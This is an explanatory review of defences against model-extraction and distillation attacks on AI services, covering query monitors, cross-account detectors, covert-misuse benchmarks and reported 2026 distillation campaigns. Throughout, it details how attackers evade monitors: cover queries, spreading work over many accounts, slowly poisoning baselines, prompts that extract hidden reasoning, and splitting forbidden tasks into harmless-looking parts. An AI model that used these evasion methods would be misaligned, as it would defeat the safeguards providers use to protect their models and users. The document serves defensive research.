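PRADA can miss an attacker who sends unaltered photographs of unrelated things, because the distances between the photographs may look normal. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduces VarDetect, which compares each user's queries with the model's training data. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. The autoencoder is trained to place the owner's pictures in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

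VarDetect keeps each user's last 100 queries and measures how far their compressed versions differ from those of the training pictures. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on a similarity score that is high for inputs close together and near zero for inputs far apart. For two groups of inputs, A and B,

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

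If the groups come from the same distribution, the terms cancel apart from chance differences.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. One attacker sent random noise, another sent altered pictures, and a third sent photographs from ImageNet. Some benign users sent pictures of the classes the model was trained to recognize, and others sent similar pictures of new classes, such as other types of sign. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect raised an alarm for all three attackers on every data set and for neither type of benign user. At 0.25, it also flagged the benign users who sent new classes of clothing or signs. At 1.0, it missed the ImageNet attacker on signs and house numbers. The paper reports only whether each test raised an alarm, so it gives no false-alarm rate across many users.

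When Pal and colleagues blocked attackers at a threshold of 0.25, the ImageNet attacker's copies were 7% to 16% accurate, compared with 81% to 93% or more without the monitor. The attacker who altered pictures still got a 76% accurate copy of the clothing model, down from 85%. That attack starts with genuine pictures, so the copy probably learned a good deal from them before the monitor raised the alarm.

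Mixing in benign pictures helped the attackers. On clothing, VarDetect caught all three attackers when attack queries made up 15% of the total and missed all three at 5%. On signs, the ImageNet attacker also escaped at 15% but was caught at 25%. The attackers would therefore have to send many times more queries to stay hidden. The paper's main text gives the threshold for these tests as 0.25, but its appendix gives 0.5. The lower value also flags some benign users.

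Pal and colleagues also report that an attacker who fully understood the autoencoder could not disguise attack pictures as benign ones. That would be surprising, because Carlini and Wagner succeeded against detectors they fully understood. But the formula printed in the paper moves each picture away from the benign region instead of towards it. If this is more than a misprint, the experiment did not test the intended attack.

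### Windows of language-model traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies MMD to text queries. The detector uses an existing language model to turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares a window of 1,500 queries with each of 20 samples of 1,500 past benign queries and averages the results. The threshold is the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between pairs of benign samples.

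With a single reference sample, this threshold flagged 5.3% of benign windows, close to the 5% one might expect. Averaging over 20 samples removes much of the random variation, and the false-alarm rate in the main tests was 0.3%. At that rate, a service that receives 10 million benign queries a day, which fill about 6,700 windows, would have about 20 false alarms daily. A small team could review that many.

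Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack queries and benign queries. The table shows the detection rate for different shares of attack queries in a window, with columns for the average over all combinations, the easiest combination, and one of the hardest.

| Attack queries | 5% of window | 10% of window | 25% of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 combinations | 59% | 94% | 100% |
| Questions wrapped in a fixed template | 100% | 100% | 100% |
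| Wikipedia text, against yes-or-no questions | 4% | 51% | 100% |

Attack queries built from a template are much easier to detect as a group than natural text on subjects similar to those of the benign queries. An alternative detector, which scores how unusual each query is and averages the scores, caught 71% of windows when 5% of the queries were attacks, but it also flagged 14% of benign windows. PRADA's original test was useless on text, raising alarms for 52% of benign streams and 49% of attack streams.

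### What cover queries do to the discrepancy

MMD can also be written as the distance between two averages. Each query corresponds to a point in a space of features, and μ is the average point for a distribution. If a share ρ of the window is attack traffic and the rest is benign, then

μ(window) = (1 − ρ) · μ(benign) + ρ · μ(attack),

and so

μ(window) − μ(benign) = ρ · [μ(attack) − μ(benign)].

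The discrepancy therefore shrinks in proportion to ρ. Liu and colleagues' detector uses the squared discrepancy, which shrinks in proportion to ρ². In a window of n queries, chance moves the average by about 1/√n and the squared discrepancy by about 1/n. The detector can distinguish the attack from chance only when ρ² is large compared with 1/n, so the window must grow roughly as 1/ρ².

At a 10% attack share, a window of 1,500 queries gave a detection rate of 94%. By this rule, a 5% share would need a window of about 6,000 queries for the same result, and a 1% share about 150,000. Those windows contain 150, 300 and 1,500 attack queries. With a hundred times as much traffic, an attacker could therefore hide ten times as many attack queries at the same detection rate, as under the square-root law. Though they do not state this rule, Liu and colleagues found that larger windows improved detection.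 On five of the combinations, the detection rate at a 5% share rose from 1% with 100 queries to 74% with 1,500.

Larger windows help only if the reference is accurate. If benign traffic drifts as far as a 5% attack would move it, this measure cannot separate the two at any window size. An attacker may also be active already when the owner collects the reference. When attack queries made up 1% of the reference, detection of windows with a 5% attack share fell from 60% to 31%. When they made up 5%, the detector missed almost all such windows because they now matched the reference. It also flagged 63% of clean windows.

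Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose queries that resembled benign ones. The attacker used Wikipedia text to copy a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. At a 5% share, this mimicry lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70%, but also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the copy lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. This test covered only one target, and Liu and colleagues say a stronger attacker could search a larger pool of text or paraphrase the queries.

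### Copying a model with public data

Attackers can also reduce the number of queries they need. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) describes an attack that sends only unaltered items from public collections and receives only hard labels. In each round, it selects the items the current copy is least certain about, narrows them to a varied subset, and keeps those most similar to earlier queries on which the copy and the target disagreed.

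The attack copied a news classifier using 1,070 articles from another news collection. The copy was 87% accurate, compared with 99% for the target. The attack also copied a digit classifier using 6,317 pictures of handwritten letters, and that copy was 87% accurate, compared with 95% for the target. A stronger photograph classifier was harder to copy. A copy made using 8,429 ImageNet pictures was only 56% accurate, compared with 92% for the target.

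Karmakar and Basu mainly tested the attack against noise added to protect privacy, so their results do not show how well a query monitor would detect it. VarDetect would probably flag letters sent to a digit classifier, since it caught other attackers who sent the wrong kind of image. News articles sent to a news classifier should be harder to detect. The news attack would also end before the first window of 1,500 queries filled, although Liu and colleagues found that windows of 100 were enough to catch nearly all undiluted attacks.

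If the attacker hid the 1,070 articles among other queries so that they made up 5% of the total, the campaign would take 21,400 queries and fill about 14 windows. At the average detection rate of 59% per window, at least one alarm would be almost certain. At the 4% rate for the hardest combinations, the chance of an alarm would be about 44% if the windows were independent. The extra queries would not deter many attackers, since all 21,400 would cost about $21 to $32 at the prices Feng and colleagues quoted for image services.

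### Benign users and additional accounts

None of these detectors was tested on the complete traffic of a working service. PRADA's simulated benign clients sent random noise images or random selections from public picture collections, except for the cars approaching signs, on which PRADA performed worst. In 13 of Liu and colleagues' 14 combinations, the benign queries also came from public research collections, and in the other they were medical questions from real chatbot conversations. In all 14, the benign test windows came from the same source as the reference. A real customer who asks 1,500 questions about tax law may differ from a service's average traffic as much as an attacker does, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3% in these tests is weak evidence of how often such customers would be flagged.

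PRADA and VarDetect also judge each account separately, and both need more than 100 queries before they can raise an alarm. An attacker could divide the 8,429 ImageNet queries among 85 accounts, and neither detector would run its test. Liu and colleagues' detector can pool many accounts, but the attacker's queries then make up a smaller share of the total. If an attacker sends 1,000 queries a day to a service that receives 10 million, the attack share is 0.01%. Under the 1/ρ² rule, the detector would need a window of 1.5 billion queries, or about 150 days of traffic, to match the 94% detection rate. By then the attacker would have sent 150,000 queries, many times more than Karmakar and Basu needed for any of their copies.

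## Tests on campaigns spread over many accounts

An attacker who divides a campaign among 50 accounts also divides the evidence. If the whole campaign would give an ideal monitor 20 nats of evidence, each account gives only 0.4 nats on average. A monitor that judges accounts separately needs 13.8 nats to flag one if it may wrongly flag only one account in a million. The attacker can also abandon each account long before its total gets that high.

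If the monitor were given the 50 accounts to combine, 20 nats would be more than enough. Providers try to link accounts through payment details, network addresses and devices, but a determined attacker can disguise these. The monitor must then rely on the queries alone, and it cannot test every possible group, because there are more than 10^60 ways to choose 50 accounts from just 364.

A test can look for accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction. Suppose 50 colluding accounts each show an interest in mathematics half a standard deviation above the average user's. None of them stands out alone, but their average is about 3.5 standard errors above normal. Benign users have special interests too, but these mostly differ, so they largely cancel out in the average of any 50 users.

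### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar, an independent researcher working alone, built a monitor of this kind and described it in an October 2026 preprint. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments, and 74 of them failed. The preprint includes the code and the log of predictions.

The benign traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with each anonymized internet address treated as one account. In most tests, 50 colluding accounts replaced benign ones and sent about 1,640 queries a week between them. That is about 33 each, similar to a typical benign account, so volume alone gave nothing away. The monitor works through each week's traffic in five steps:

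1. A language model turns every query into a list of numbers, as in Liu and colleagues' detector. The monitor combines each account's queries into a fingerprint of the subjects it kept returning to.
2. It compares each fingerprint with the benign traffic of the previous four weeks, so that an account does not look unusual for asking about a popular subject.
3. It compares all the accounts with one another and picks out the group whose fingerprints deviate most strongly in a shared direction.
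4. It scores this group by how far its queries concentrate on a broad subject, relative to how many are near-copies of each other. Benign groups often send near-copies, for example from a company's scripts, and this lowers their score.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of scores from past weeks.

Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of traffic. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and no alarm without it. When the colluders sent machine-generated mathematics questions, the monitor detected them in 93% of tests, while monitors that examined each account separately detected them in at most 1%. It detected 62% of campaigns that sent programming questions, but only 1% of those that sent instructions on a wide range of subjects. Nearly all the accounts it flagged were colluding, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluding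 accounts, so a provider that closed the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign's accounts open.

The third step handled cover queries poorly. When half of each colluder's queries were real questions from other users, detection fell from 85% to 21%. The first version of the monitor gives more weight to accounts that deviate strongly, so a benign user who asks only about chemistry can outweigh several diluted colluders. Dilution mainly shrinks a colluder's deviation and changes its direction little, so Khilar scaled all the deviations to the same length and ignored how concentrated each account was on its own. This direction-only version, which the preprint calls hollowed selection, detected 44% to 48% of the diluted campaigns.

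### The test on later weeks

Khilar had chosen these improvements after seeing results on the same 24 weeks, which tends to make a method look better than it is. For a fairer test, Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The table shows how often three versions of the monitor raised an alarm. The multi-group version also uses only directions, but it scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

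| Traffic | First version | Direction-only | Multi-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Generated mathematics questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with half cover queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real user queries, half of them mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Benign benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benign benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

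Only the direction-only version still detected campaigns in which half the queries were cover. It caught 50% to 57% of them in three runs with different campaigns, 89% when a second language model performed the first step, and 96% when the monitor examined the week's whole population instead of a sample. The campaign in the fourth row uses the mixture that theory predicts is hardest to detect, and none of the three versions detected it more than 4% of the time. A simpler test that counts queries on each subject caught 10% of these campaigns, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% on samples to 11% on whole populations.

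The false-alarm rates in the table are nearly double the 1% that Khilar aimed for, and 17 weeks are too few to measure such rates well. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 24 weeks could have a true rate of 12%. Small rates also add up. If weeks are independent, a rate of 1.8% a week gives about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks, which matches what Khilar observed.

### Benign coordination

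Ordinary users also act in groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework before a deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar requests from several accounts. A population monitor therefore always finds some group that stands out, and it can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive benign group. Khilar defines the benign-coordination barrier as the score that the most distinctive benign group exceeds in only 1% of weeks, so a provider can measure it without having seen any attack.

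In a simulation, 20 of 100 accounts worked together to copy an image classifier. The monitor detected them every time when benign users behaved independently, but never when a single group of ten benign users shared a narrow interest. Such benign groups scored 83 to 159 on the monitor's measure of concentration, while the attackers scored 26 to 30.

The benchmark runs in the table cause the same problem on real traffic. They send a published set of mathematics questions from several accounts, much as a group copying the model would, and the provider cannot see what the senders do with the answers in either case. The monitor detects groups of accounts that concentrate on a subject ordinary users seldom ask about. Khilar had expected it to recognise machine-generated questions because they cluster by subject without repeating each other, but in one experiment it detected coordinated questions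 written by people more often, in 94% of tests compared with 79% for generated ones. Benign runs of a broad exam covering many subjects triggered it only 2% to 7% of the time.

The amount of benign coordination also changes over time. Khilar compared how strongly accounts aligned with one another before and after shuffling queries between accounts at random. Real traffic was 1.14 times as aligned as shuffled traffic in the development weeks and 2.22 times as aligned in the later weeks. This increase helps explain why two versions of the monitor could no longer detect campaigns that used cover queries.

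A provider therefore cannot set its threshold by shuffling past traffic, because shuffling breaks up the benign groups that the monitor should not flag. A fixed threshold also fails. Thresholds that Khilar set on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks, instead of the intended 1%. The maximum-mean-discrepancy test of Liu and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 0.3% in their own experiments. On Khilar's whole weekly populations, it raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, even though its thresholds came from recent weeks.

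### What staying hidden costs the attacker

To measure how much an undetected campaign helps an attacker, Khilar trained small language models, the students, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. One student had 360 million parameters and solved only 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems before training. The table shows how many percentage points its score rose from 3,000 queries.

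| Campaign | Detected by | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics questions | All three versions | 10.4 | 100% |
| The same, with half cover queries | Direction-only version | 7.6 | 73% |
| Questions rewritten in the style of real users | None | 4.4 | 42% |
| Real user queries, half of them mathematics | None | 2.2 | 21% |

The student model learned nothing from cover queries. When they made up half of a campaign, the student learned about as much as it did from a campaign half the size with no cover queries. An attacker can make up this loss by sending twice as many queries.

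The attacker found it harder to come up with useful questions that also looked ordinary. Khilar had a small language model rewrite 5,000 mathematics problems in the style of real users, but a classifier trained to spot the rewrites accepted only 395 as genuine. For the campaign in the third row, all the rewrites were resampled to match real questions as closely as possible, which left the equivalent of 151 different questions. A stronger model would probably write more convincing questions, which would make hiding easier.

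An attacker who resells access to the chatbot has a much larger supply of questions, because customers write them. Some reported campaigns have worked this way, but Khilar did not simulate it. The resulting traffic could look exactly like that of ordinary users, leaving a query monitor with no evidence.

Hiding the campaign did not measurably reduce what the student model learned when it already had the skill. A different model, which could already solve about a third of the problems, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900. It gained just as much when half the questions were cover. The questions probably taught it how to present its answers, since it could already do much of the mathematics. An attacker with such a model needs only two queries from each of 50 accounts.

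These estimates are rough. The 42% figure comes from one small student model, one set of 400 problems and two training runs. The difference between 2.2 and 4.4 points is only about nine problems. The answers also came from published datasets and old chat logs instead of the model under attack, and the student might have learned more or less from that model's answers.

An attacker may also prefer not to hide, since the monitor reports only once a week. By the end of the first week, a campaign of plain mathematics questions has sent 1,640 queries, enough for a gain of about 8.8 points according to Khilar's measurements. That is twice what the best hidden campaign gained with 3,000 queries. The provider can then close the accounts, but the attacker keeps the answers. Hiding would be worthwhile for this attacker only if the monitor reacted within days or hours.

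### Large populations

Khilar's 50 colluders made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05%.

To study smaller shares, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000. The first version of the monitor detected every campaign among 250 accounts and none among 10,000. The colluders' own group still scored above the threshold at every size, so the campaign could still be detected in principle, but the monitor picked out the wrong accounts. The multi-group version found 93% to 100% of undiluted campaigns, but only 17% among 10,000 accounts when half the queries were cover queries.

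Those results used thresholds set on the test data, which a provider cannot do. With thresholds set on past data, the best version of the monitor raised false alarms 5% of the time. Combining accounts from different weeks also breaks up benign groups that were active in the same week, so real populations of this size may be harder to monitor. Khilar found no monitor that was both well calibrated and effective when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or fewer.

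The method is more promising when a provider already has some leads. In one test, 30% of the colluders were already known, such as from payment records. Adding the 50 accounts most closely aligned with them raised the share of the campaign identified to between 96% and 100% in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. This test also assumed that the provider knew how many colluders there were.

### Slow poisoning of the baseline

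Khilar's monitor, like Liu and colleagues' detector, was weaker when its baseline of normal queries included attack queries. Khilar tested a campaign that grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, so that its queries became part of the baseline. On the later weeks, this cut detection from 98% to 32% for the direction-only version of the monitor, from 80% to 2% for the first version and from 89% to zero for the multi-group version.

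A small amount of contamination is enough to distort the threshold because the threshold depends on the highest past scores. If the monitor has stored 1,000 scores and sets its threshold to exclude the top 1%, about ten high scores from the attacker's campaign can determine it. Using a longer history is impractical because eight contaminated weeks would make up less than 1% of the record only if the record covered more than 800 weeks, or about 15 years.

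A provider can keep an old baseline that the attacker could not have influenced. In the development weeks, using such a baseline raised detection of a gradual campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2% because benign traffic had since changed. Khilar recommends using an old baseline alongside the current one and checking how the thresholds drift.

Khilar also tested a method that needs no baseline. The provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts become busier in response. Changes in ordinary traffic would match the random schedule only by chance. In 12-week simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the group, provided that the group contained about half the colluders. It gave one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign. But benign teams that switch accounts when one slows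 down also triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs. The method also takes 12 weeks and slows service for some innocent users.

### Misuse split into harmless-looking questions

Someone who wants help with a forbidden task can split it into questions that look harmless, but these questions may still give a monitor some reason for suspicion, which most extraction queries do not.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps an attacker and how easily a monitor can detect it. For their benchmark, they wanted questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models without safeguards get wrong. They also required several strong models to agree on the answer, in place of expert checking. About 1% of the generated candidates qualified, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. The benchmark also has a smaller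 set on cybersecurity.

In the attack, a weak model without safeguards splits a question into parts, sends them to a strong model and combines the replies. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak, which disguises the whole request, raised this to 19%, and splitting the questions raised it to as much as 51%.

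The split questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The usual measure is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful query above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless queries came from permitted questions on similar subjects, so they were probably harder to distinguish from the harmful ones than most everyday traffic would be.

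Judging an account's whole history helped, but cover queries limited the benefit. Enough cover queries push the suspicious ones out of a short history, so Brown and colleagues kept the 30 most suspicious queries from each account, however old, and had a language model judge them together. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained classifier.

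When one query in 100 was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases, 13% of the flags were correct, compared with 1.5% for judging queries separately. Keeping the most suspicious queries was a large improvement, but most flags were still wrong. The paper's false-positive rates are just 100% minus the share of correct flags, so they do not measure how many innocent users the monitor would flag. The paper reports similar results when only one query in 4,000 was harmful, but these are hard to interpret. It describes histories of at most 400 queries, and at that rate most attackers would not have sent any harmful ones.

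This defence tracks one account at a time, so an attacker can evade it by spreading the questions over several accounts. Brown and colleagues note that creating each new account takes effort and suggest that providers could require stronger proof of identity. Frequent switching between accounts may also look suspicious.

### Watching many accounts as requests arrive

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later project under the same lead author, extends this idea to many accounts. The attacker divides a cybersecurity task among AI agents in different accounts, so that each agent sees only a small part. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read each conversation separately caught about 20% of these attacks. It caught nearly all attacks that divided the task within one conversation.

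Khilar's monitor reviews a week at a time, which would be too late to stop an intrusion. The monitor that Brown and colleagues designed checks each request before the agent may continue:

1. An ordinary safety monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, as Khilar's monitor does with queries, and assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar conversations from all accounts. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
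3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and removes exact duplicates.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the collected excerpts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The system compares each request only with cluster centres, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The final step is slow but seldom runs, so about 99% of requests had almost no added delay.

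Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic that mixed the attacks with recorded conversations from coding and web-browsing tasks. The table compares this monitor with the ordinary one at several thresholds.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
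| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85% | 4.3% |

Comparing accounts caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, or caught the same share of attacks with about half the false alarms. But both monitors did worse when there was more benign traffic, and attacks still made up about 1% of conversations in the harder test. With 27,200 benign conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% means about 400 wrong refusals. The benign traffic was recorded coding and web tasks, so these rates are weak evidence of how the monitors would treat professional security testers, whose work looks most like an attack.

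An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused even one harmful request, so the attacker might still have finished the task by rewording the request or using another account. The paper also reports that the new monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier. On a measure close to the worst case, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37 to 25. But the paper does not give the ordinary monitor's false-alarm rate for that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if both monitors had the same false-alarm rate.

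Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that using different vocabulary for related parts of a task could scatter those parts over neighbouring clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to examine several related clusters together and to show the language model only the most suspicious excerpts. They acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise each part can still complete some of a task.

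The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People trying to get past a safety filter tend to reuse variations of the same text, even after changing accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other conversations. It would probably be much less useful against model extraction, because it gathers evidence only from requests that already look somewhat suspicious, and a mathematics question does not look suspicious.

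## What has been seen on deployed services

In 2026, several language model providers published accounts of attacks on their own services. Most describe distillation, the usual name for model extraction when the target is a language model. These accounts come from the US government and from companies that say rivals copied their models, so the claims about who ran each campaign are allegations.

### The reported campaigns

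In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that control large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers, which served as cover queries.

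Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic now accuses seven Chinese laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It attributes the largest campaign, which peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, to Alibaba. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) gives figures for several of the others. The table shows the cases with a published number of accounts. The last column is a simple division that ignores differences in how long each account survived.

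| Alleged operator | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | June and July | 3.4 million | 273 | 12,500 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had copied American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release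 GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign against its own models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The earliest activity it found dated from the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to make it reproduce its protected reasoning, which is normally left out of its answers. They did this without breaking into any database. In November, OpenAI attributed some attempts of this kind to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

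### What gave the campaigns away

Much of the reported traffic was conspicuous. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 860 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. unwire.hk reports that every request contained the same fixed prompt, which made Claude write out its internal reasoning. In February, Anthropic gave an example of a prompt requesting expert data analysis with complete reasoning. A single copy would look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

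Laboratory detectors should find this kind of repetition easily. Liu and colleagues' detector caught every test window in which just 5% of queries used a fixed template. A provider that already knows the text of a single fixed prompt can simply search for it.

Other clues came from outside the text of the requests. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. It attributed the campaigns using network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. The metadata led to specific researchers in DeepSeek's case and matched the public profiles of senior staff in Moonshot's. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

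| Signal | Reported case | Closest laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic on a few subjects | All three February campaigns | Khilar's search for groups of accounts |
| Shared or repeated text | Alibaba and the February campaigns | Liu and colleagues' windows of queries |
| Payments and timing | DeepSeek in February | Khilar's test with some colluders already known |
| Network addresses and metadata | All three February campaigns | The same test |
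| Reaction to a new model | MiniMax | Khilar's test of slowing some accounts down |

Public collections of queries rarely include payment records or full network data, so researchers mostly test detectors that read only the queries. In this respect the experiments are harder on the defender than the reported cases were, because they assume the attacker has hidden every other link between the accounts. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for several more signals that don't depend on the text: heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large company.

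None of these signals is conclusive. Ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it appears, and a start-up whose product becomes popular may go from no traffic to its maximum overnight. The metadata that named individual researchers was much stronger evidence, but an attacker can avoid leaving it.

### Requests written by real users

Moonshot allegedly passed requests from customers of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as Kimi's own. This relay would be much harder to detect from queries. DeepSeek allegedly identified people who were using third-party coding tools and also relayed their requests to Claude, in over 12.1 million exchanges during 14 days of July. Anthropic says both companies used the replies as training data, according to The Straits Times.

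Khilar's experiments did not include campaigns like these, in which real customers write the questions. The requests may still differ from Claude's usual traffic in language or subject, because Kimi has different customers. But the accounts in the ten-day relay averaged only five or six requests a day, so most would probably have made too few requests for PRADA or VarDetect to raise an alarm. A provider would have to rely largely on payment and network data to find such a relay.

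Relaying exposes the people who wrote the requests. They thought they were using one company's chatbot, but their text went to another company in another country. According to unwire.hk, the leaked material included working login credentials for an organisation connected to Russia's defence ministry.

Anthropic also accused SenseTime, another Chinese company, of buying records of Claude conversations from data suppliers. A buyer of such records sends no queries, so the provider can only try to catch whoever collected them.

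One case that did not involve distillation resembles the experiments by Brown and colleagues in which attackers split a forbidden task into parts. According to unwire.hk, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for weapons and divided the work among separate conversations so that no single prompt revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests and missed others. The group tested a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had built a working weapon.

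### Replies, and the limits of the evidence

The accused companies appear to have said little in public about the 2026 allegations. Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the American agencies' accusations groundless. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted similar allegations in 2025, and that Anthropic and Google revived them in 2026.

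The accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. It argues that rapid progress by Chinese laboratories does not show that the restrictions have failed, because much of that progress depends on copying American models. These interests don't make the accusations false, but outsiders cannot examine the logs behind them. Similar accusations from OpenAI and the US agencies lend some support, but the accounts may not be independent, because Anthropic shares technical evidence with other laboratories and the authorities, and OpenAI shares its own with other providers.

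Selection bias is also a problem, because a provider can report only the campaigns it detects. Suppose attackers run 10 careless campaigns and 20 careful ones in a year, and the provider detects 90% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. It would report nine careless campaigns and one careful one, although careful campaigns were twice as common. The repeated prompts and shared payment methods may therefore be typical only of the campaigns that are detected.

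The reported totals also do not measure how much the copying helped. An exchange might contain a valuable piece of reasoning or a trivial question from a reseller's customer. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone cannot establish that, because it does not show how well the models would have done without the data.

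### Restrictions on accounts and reasoning

After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types attackers had used most often. It also built classifiers to detect requests meant to extract reasoning, and tools to find coordinated accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that newer methods have reduced the data collected by distillers by around 90% to 99%. They mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than the answers alone. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three groups of measures:

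- Stored reasoning is harder to move or reuse. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, only the organisation that made a request can access the reasoning it produced.
- Two classifiers look for direct and indirect attempts to make the model reveal its full reasoning.
- Anthropic links accounts by their wording, payments and timing. It has banned tens of thousands of them, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began.

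The figure of 90% to 99% comes from Anthropic's own count of the reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) that distillers extracted on its platform. KultureGeek points out that no independent audit has confirmed it, and that attackers may have moved to other providers. The count also omits tokens from campaigns that Anthropic doesn't detect, so it would fall if attackers simply became better at hiding.

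Even a real reduction of this size could leave a lot of data. If it applied evenly to a campaign as large as the one attributed to Alibaba, 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges would remain, which is 10 to 100 times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

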